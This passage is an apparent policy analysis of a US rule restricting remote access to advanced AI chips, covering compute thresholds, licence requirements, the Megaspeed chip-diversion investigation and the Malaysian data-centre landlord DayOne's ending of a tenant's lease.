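According to Nvidia's specifications, the B200 performs about 4,500 to 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, depending on the system it is in. (Nvidia often advertises double these figures by assuming an arithmetic shortcut that TPP does not count.) Multiplying by eight bits gives a TPP of 36,000 to 40,000, so it takes between 300 and 333 B200s to reach the threshold. For the known rentals, the table uses a TPP of 40,000 per chip for the GB200 racks in Aolani's plan and 36,000 for the other Blackwell chips.

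| Rental | Chips | Total TPP | Compared with the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 servers in Malaysia, if they held H100s | 2,400 | 38 million | 3 times |
| The same servers, if they held A100s | 2,400 | 11.98 million | Just under |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 times |
| Tencent in Japan | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 times |
| ByteDance's plan with Aolani | 36,000 | 1.44 billion | 120 times |

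The first two rows describe the developer whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia. Nobody has reported which chips it rented. The A100, the generation before the H100, has a TPP of 4,992. A cluster of 2,400 A100s would have been fewer than five chips short of the threshold.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across several buildings if these are "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But the rule adds up computing power by data centre, so a developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would apparently stay below the threshold at every one. The developer would struggle to train a single large model this way, because it would have to connect the sites, which might then count as linked. It could more easily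 use the chips for separate experiments or to answer users' requests.

### Recommender systems and ByteDance

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees. BIS says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". TikTok depends on a recommender system, so the exemption, read plainly, lets ByteDance rent any number of advanced chips abroad to run and improve TikTok's feed.

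It would not cover the training of ByteDance's Doubao models, or most of the work for which ByteDance reportedly wanted Aolani's chips. The same chips can do all of these jobs, so a neocloud that rents 10,000 chips to ByteDance for recommendations would have to find out whether ByteDance was also using some of them to train a language model. Before the rule appeared, Tan had warned that controls based on the content of the work would leave providers to make this distinction.

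### The licence for five countries

Citing the risk of diversion, BIS separately required a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which Stan says are monthly.

An American cloud company can therefore keep bringing chips into Johor without this licence, but it still needs a licence to supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese customer. A Singaporean or Malaysian neocloud needs one even if all its customers are local. Aolani now needs one for whatever share of its 22,000 planned Blackwell Ultras is going to Malaysia, but the rest are going to the Philippines, which is not one of the five countries. A 30-day grace period covers some shipments that were already on their way, but it is too short to help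 with deliveries in 2027.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

In the rule's preamble, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and notes that suppliers already needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for" Chinese-headquartered companies. If a neocloud orders chips to fill a contract with ByteDance, the chips are arguably "for" ByteDance, which would mean the seller should have had a licence all along. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access, and advises operators to reassess their enforcement risk.

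The best argument against such a reading is that BIS itself had treated renting as uncontrolled in 2009 and again in 2023. The preamble also describes the restrictions as new. But the 2009 letter was about the rental service, not the sale of chips to a neocloud that had already promised them to one Chinese customer, so a court could treat the two differently.

BIS has not used the rule to announce penalties for past rentals. A data centre that keeps serving Chinese companies above the threshold without a licence after the 90 days will "face future export restrictions", which could leave it unable to buy more chips. This is a serious threat for a neocloud that plans to expand, but less so for an owner content to rent out its existing chips until they wear out.

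### Enforcement and the response abroad

BIS was already struggling and will now have to judge many more applications. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* described licensing delays and staff losses at the agency. Its work will also continue after it decides whether chips may go to Malaysia, because a data centre can change its customers at any time after delivery.

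Customers can also be hard to identify. Megaspeed ran chips for Alibaba in Malaysia. According to documents that Bloomberg reviewed and The Next Web describes, the deal went through a Singaporean shell company under a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owned. The rule covers this structure because it is based on the customer's ultimate parent, but a supplier first has to find out who that parent is. Tan adds that customers can use virtual private networks to hide their location.

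BIS wants foreign governments to help, and it has threatened those that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. This puts pressure on Malaysia, whose government had let data centres choose their customers. Tan had predicted that Southeast Asian governments would object to US rules on data centres in their countries, which stand to lose revenue. In Singapore, Aolani's lenders were reconsidering their loan before the end of the month.

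China's commerce ministry responded to the May guidance by repeating its long-standing opposition to US chip controls. China could respond more strongly, as it did in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earths after the United States extended other export controls to Chinese companies' majority-owned subsidiaries. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. According to Tan, China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers depend on.

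## DayOne, its tenants and the scrutiny of both

BIS now expects data centre landlords to trace the owners of every company that uses their buildings, which they may struggle to do. DayOne is one of the largest of these landlords in Johor, and in November 2026 the United States put one of DayOne's tenants on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

### From GDS International to DayOne

DayOne began as GDS International, the overseas arm of the Shanghai data-centre company GDS Holdings, and took its present name in 2025. It sold new shares to outside investors, including the SoftBank Vision Fund, the American investment firm Coatue Management and Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel. In June 2026 it closed its third funding round (Series C), worth $4.5 billion, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg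 story.

Each time DayOne sold new shares, GDS's percentage stake fell. By 29 April 2026 GDS owned about 19.9 per cent, which GDS Holdings (2026) valued at more than $2.2 billion at the price the new investors had paid. That implies a value of about $11 billion for the whole company. Earlier in the year DayOne had bought back $385 million of its shares from GDS, its former parent, at the same price.

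GDS still has a large financial interest in DayOne. It made a net profit of 2.65 billion yuan ($385 million) in the first quarter of 2026, about four-fifths of it from investments in other companies, mainly DayOne. Most of this was a paper gain, recorded because DayOne had issued new shares at a high price. The DoNews commentary *万国数据474亿有息负债压顶，靠DayOne赚了30亿、AI算力爆发主营利润却下滑* calculates that DayOne contributed 3.1 billion yuan to GDS's profit in the first half of the year, while GDS's pre-tax profit, which excludes those gains, fell by 29 per cent.

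GDS calls DayOne "independent" but accounts for its stake by the equity method, which US accounting rules reserve for investors with significant influence over a company without controlling it. The companies also share a director, Gary Wojtaszek. GDS's influence probably does not make DayOne Chinese under the headquarters test, because DayOne's head office is in Singapore and a shareholder with less than a fifth of a company is not normally its parent.

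DayOne has also borrowed heavily to build in Johor. In October 2026, seven banks agreed to lend it another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion), doubling the financing it had arranged in 2025 (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

### The Nusajaya campus

DayOne provides buildings, power and cooling, and rents out capacity by the megawatt. No report identifies it as an owner of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, an entry in the research group's directory of large AI data centres, gives the best public estimate of what DayOne's buildings might contain. As of 2 October 2026, Epoch estimated that the Nusajaya campus in Johor had 473 megawatts of power for computing equipment and computing power equal to that of 584,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The entry lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

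Epoch's researchers use satellite and drone pictures to count buildings and see how far construction has progressed. They estimate power use from the cooling equipment visible in the pictures, because nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat. They check the result against DayOne's statements about its capacity. They then convert the power estimate into an estimate of computing capacity, based on which chips were available when each building opened and how efficient those chips are.

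The table shows Epoch's estimates for three dates. The last column divides the added power by the added computing, to show how much the choice of chip matters.

| Date | Buildings in operation | Power (MW) | Computing power in H100s | Kilowatts per H100 of added computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | 2 | 50 | 34,000 | 1.5 |
| January 2026 | 6 | 240 | 282,000 | 0.8 |
| October 2026 | 10 | 473 | 584,000 | 0.8 |

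Epoch assumes the later buildings contain newer chips, so its estimate of power per unit of computing falls by about half after the first two. It names the H100 and the B300, a Blackwell chip, as the types in use. If every building contained H100s, the same 473 megawatts would support only about 320,000 of them. If some halls contained ordinary servers or stood partly empty, the number would be lower still.

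The October figure is also a projection. Epoch's latest satellite image dates from 27 March 2026, and in early April work was still under way at the edges of the last four buildings. Epoch allowed three months to finish them and three more to bring them up to full capacity. Nobody has published an image or company statement confirming that this happened on time.

The estimate leaves out three older buildings on the campus because the newer phase was reportedly the first in the region that could support large-scale AI computing. DayOne's own figure of 390 megawatts in service in Johor on 30 January 2026 includes those buildings and a second site at Kempas. Epoch attributes 240 of those megawatts to the newer Nusajaya buildings.

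Satellite pictures cannot show who owns the servers or who logs in to them. Epoch's estimate of the capital cost, $17.9 billion or about $38 million a megawatt, offers a slight clue about ownership. That is several times the normal cost of a data-centre building with its power and cooling, so most of the money must be for servers. DayOne's Series C round and its Johor loans total less than $12 billion, and it also has sites in other countries to pay for. This is consistent with DayOne being a landlord whose tenants buy their own chips, although it does not prove that DayOne owns none.

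It matters a good deal who the tenants are, because even at half of Epoch's figure, the campus would have nearly six times the computing power that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all of Malaysia through 2027.

### Who rents from DayOne

The reporting on DayOne names one tenant, Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore neocloud Megaspeed. The name comes from anonymous sources familiar with DayOne's talks with its lenders. GDS's first-quarter results do not break down DayOne's revenue by customer or country.

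News stories about DayOne often mention ByteDance and Alibaba, but usually to explain why Southeast Asia has built so many data centres. Bloomberg's December 2026 story does this and does not call either company a tenant. A Chinese company could also use chips in a DayOne building by renting them from a neocloud there, without being DayOne's tenant itself. Speedmatrix reportedly rented chips to Alibaba this way at YTL's Johor data centre, but nobody has reported who used its servers at DayOne.

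DayOne probably gets substantial business from Chinese companies, given its origins and how much of Johor's demand comes from them, but public evidence does not show what share of its business they account for. A US listing would have helped, since a company selling shares there normally has to disclose any customers its business depends on, but DayOne's listing is now on hold.

### The Megaspeed investigation

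Megaspeed gives Chinese customers remote access to its Nvidia chips, which was lawful until November 2026 for a neocloud with no Chinese parent. It is accused of also diverting chips into China.

The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department set out the history in a joint statement on 17 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

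The handover to the Justice Department is in dispute. The New York Times reported on 9 November 2026 that Commerce had halted its own investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators, citing the approval of senior Commerce officials. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) adds the department's reply that those officials had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia and had not interfered. The joint statement presents the handover as a step forward in the case. It announced no charges against Megaspeed and gave no number of missing chips.

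According to a Hindustan Times headline, Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit early in 2026 at the request of the United States and found unused racks but no Nvidia chips. Empty racks would be consistent with the company having moved its chips elsewhere or never having installed any. Investigators would need to know how many chips Nvidia's partners had delivered to that address to determine which had happened.

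In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres, a landlord owned by the American private-equity firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites because of the US investigation. American banks that had lent to Bridge's Malaysian business then tightened the wording of their loan documents to protect themselves if a tenant turned out to have broken US law.

On 23 November, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to the US Entity List. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) notes that the filing appeared hours after Nvidia's board brought back Jensen Huang, whose brief departure as chief executive had drawn attention to Megaspeed. The investigation had begun about two years earlier, so the scandal may explain the timing of the rule but not BIS's initial interest in the company.

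Anyone supplying a listed company with goods, software or technology covered by the EAR now needs a licence, which BIS will presume it should refuse. Listing a company requires less evidence than a criminal conviction. The rule, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, but does not find that any of them diverted a chip.

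One of the other five, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to a Reuters report that CNBC cited. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its reputation. Selling advanced chips to Apex without a licence would breach the headquarters test, a separate matter from diversion.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law. It told the Associated Press that Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate. It also said no verifiable evidence supported the press reports about its business.

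Singapore is still investigating. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that his government was in discussions with the Americans and did not want companies to use Singapore "as a conduit" for getting round US export controls.

### The end of the Speedmatrix lease

DayOne began contacting its lenders on 24 November, straight after the listing. It told them it would formally end its contracts with Speedmatrix, which rented 18 megawatts from it, within 90 days. If the 90 days began on 24 November, they end on 22 February 2027, five days after the remote-access rule's deadline for existing data centres.

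Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) describes Speedmatrix as registered in Singapore, but the Entity List puts it in Malaysia. Its name also includes "Sdn Bhd", the usual suffix for a Malaysian private company.

Eighteen megawatts is less than 5 per cent of the 390 megawatts that DayOne had in service in Johor in January 2026, and less than 4 per cent of Epoch's later figure for Nusajaya alone. But it could run almost 14,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each, or about 18 times the remote-access rule's threshold. Nobody has reported how many chips Speedmatrix installed there.

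DayOne acted within a day of the listing, but later than others in the trade. Nvidia had refused to sell to Megaspeed since June 2025, and Bridge had removed it nine months before. DayOne may not have known about the "no sell" list, which the US government made public only in November 2026. It has not publicly explained why it kept Megaspeed as a tenant after Bridge removed it, and it did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

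Neither the joint statement nor the Entity List rule names DayOne, and none of the reports on the lease mentions any authority accusing it. Having Speedmatrix as a tenant was not in itself a breach of US export controls. The listing does not clearly forbid DayOne to rent Speedmatrix a hall, because the Entity List restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, not floor space. DayOne could breach the restrictions, however, if it supplied the tenant with American equipment or technical help.

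### What a landlord can know

A landlord is better placed to notice the diversion of servers than to identify who uses them remotely. Servers are heavy and pass through doors that the landlord guards, so its staff would probably notice if a tenant shipped out hundreds of them. The tenant's electricity use would also fall. A landlord would also have reason to question a tenant that leased 18 megawatts but used only two for a year, although new tenants often take months to fill a hall.

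The landlord can count the racks in its building but does not know how many chips the tenant ordered, while Nvidia and the server makers know roughly how many they sold but cannot see how many were installed. A neocloud could therefore order 10,000 chips, install 4,000 and send the rest to China without either side noticing, unless somebody compared their records. BIS can ask for both, as it did when it requested Nvidia's sales records and then inspected Megaspeed in person.

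The landlord has much less evidence to work with when the chips stay in the data centre and a Chinese company uses them remotely, because the servers draw the same power whoever the customer is. The lease could require the tenant to provide a list of its customers and let the landlord audit it, but the landlord would still depend on the tenant's honesty. Even an honest tenant might provide only the name of a shell company, like the one Alibaba reportedly used for its deal with Megaspeed.

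The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) forbid anyone to store, service or finance a controlled item knowing that somebody has broken the export rules in connection with it, or is about to. A landlord that unknowingly houses diverted chips does not break this rule, but a landlord or its lender may count as knowing if it ignores obvious warnings. Public reports of a criminal investigation would not prove that a tenant's chips were illegal, but they would make it harder for the landlord to argue that it had no reason to ask about them.

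### Pressure from lenders and investors

The quickest pressure on DayOne came from its need for money. Lenders to a data centre are repaid from its tenants' rent, so they have reason to worry when the United States cuts a tenant off from new chips and parts. They also face legal risk themselves. DayOne had agreed its latest Johor loans only about six weeks before the listing, and it still has buildings to fill.

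Share investors had even more influence. DayOne has put on hold a US listing that was meant to raise billions of dollars. It may try again in 2027, but people familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that it would have to remove every link to Megaspeed and related companies before investors would reconsider. GDS also has an interest in a successful listing, which would make it easier to sell its remaining shares in DayOne.

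Faced with that choice, DayOne had little reason to keep Speedmatrix, which took up less than 5 per cent of its Johor capacity. The case is a poor guide to how DayOne would treat a customer that filled several buildings. Losing a customer of that size could endanger the loan repayments, so the banks that wanted Speedmatrix out might prefer to give the larger tenant time to apply for a licence.

### What the remote-access rule asks of DayOne

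A landlord that owns no chips does not normally need a licence under the remote-access rule. But because the threshold applies to each data centre, suppliers will need to know who is already using the building before they ship to it. DayOne will therefore have to collect information about its tenants' customers even where it does not need a licence.

If a neocloud in a shared building serves ByteDance above the threshold without a licence, BIS could restrict future chip shipments to the data centre. Whether that would also affect unrelated tenants in the building depends on what BIS counts as the "data centre". A landlord has good reason to address this risk in its leases, for example by requiring tenants to disclose their large Chinese customers and reserving the right to evict those that do not.

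The separate licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia may affect DayOne's revenue more. Companies with American parents are exempt. Epoch expected DayOne's last four buildings at Nusajaya to reach full capacity in October 2026, just before the requirement began. Tenants without an American parent would now need a licence for any chips they had not yet installed, and American cloud companies would be the easiest replacements for those tenants.
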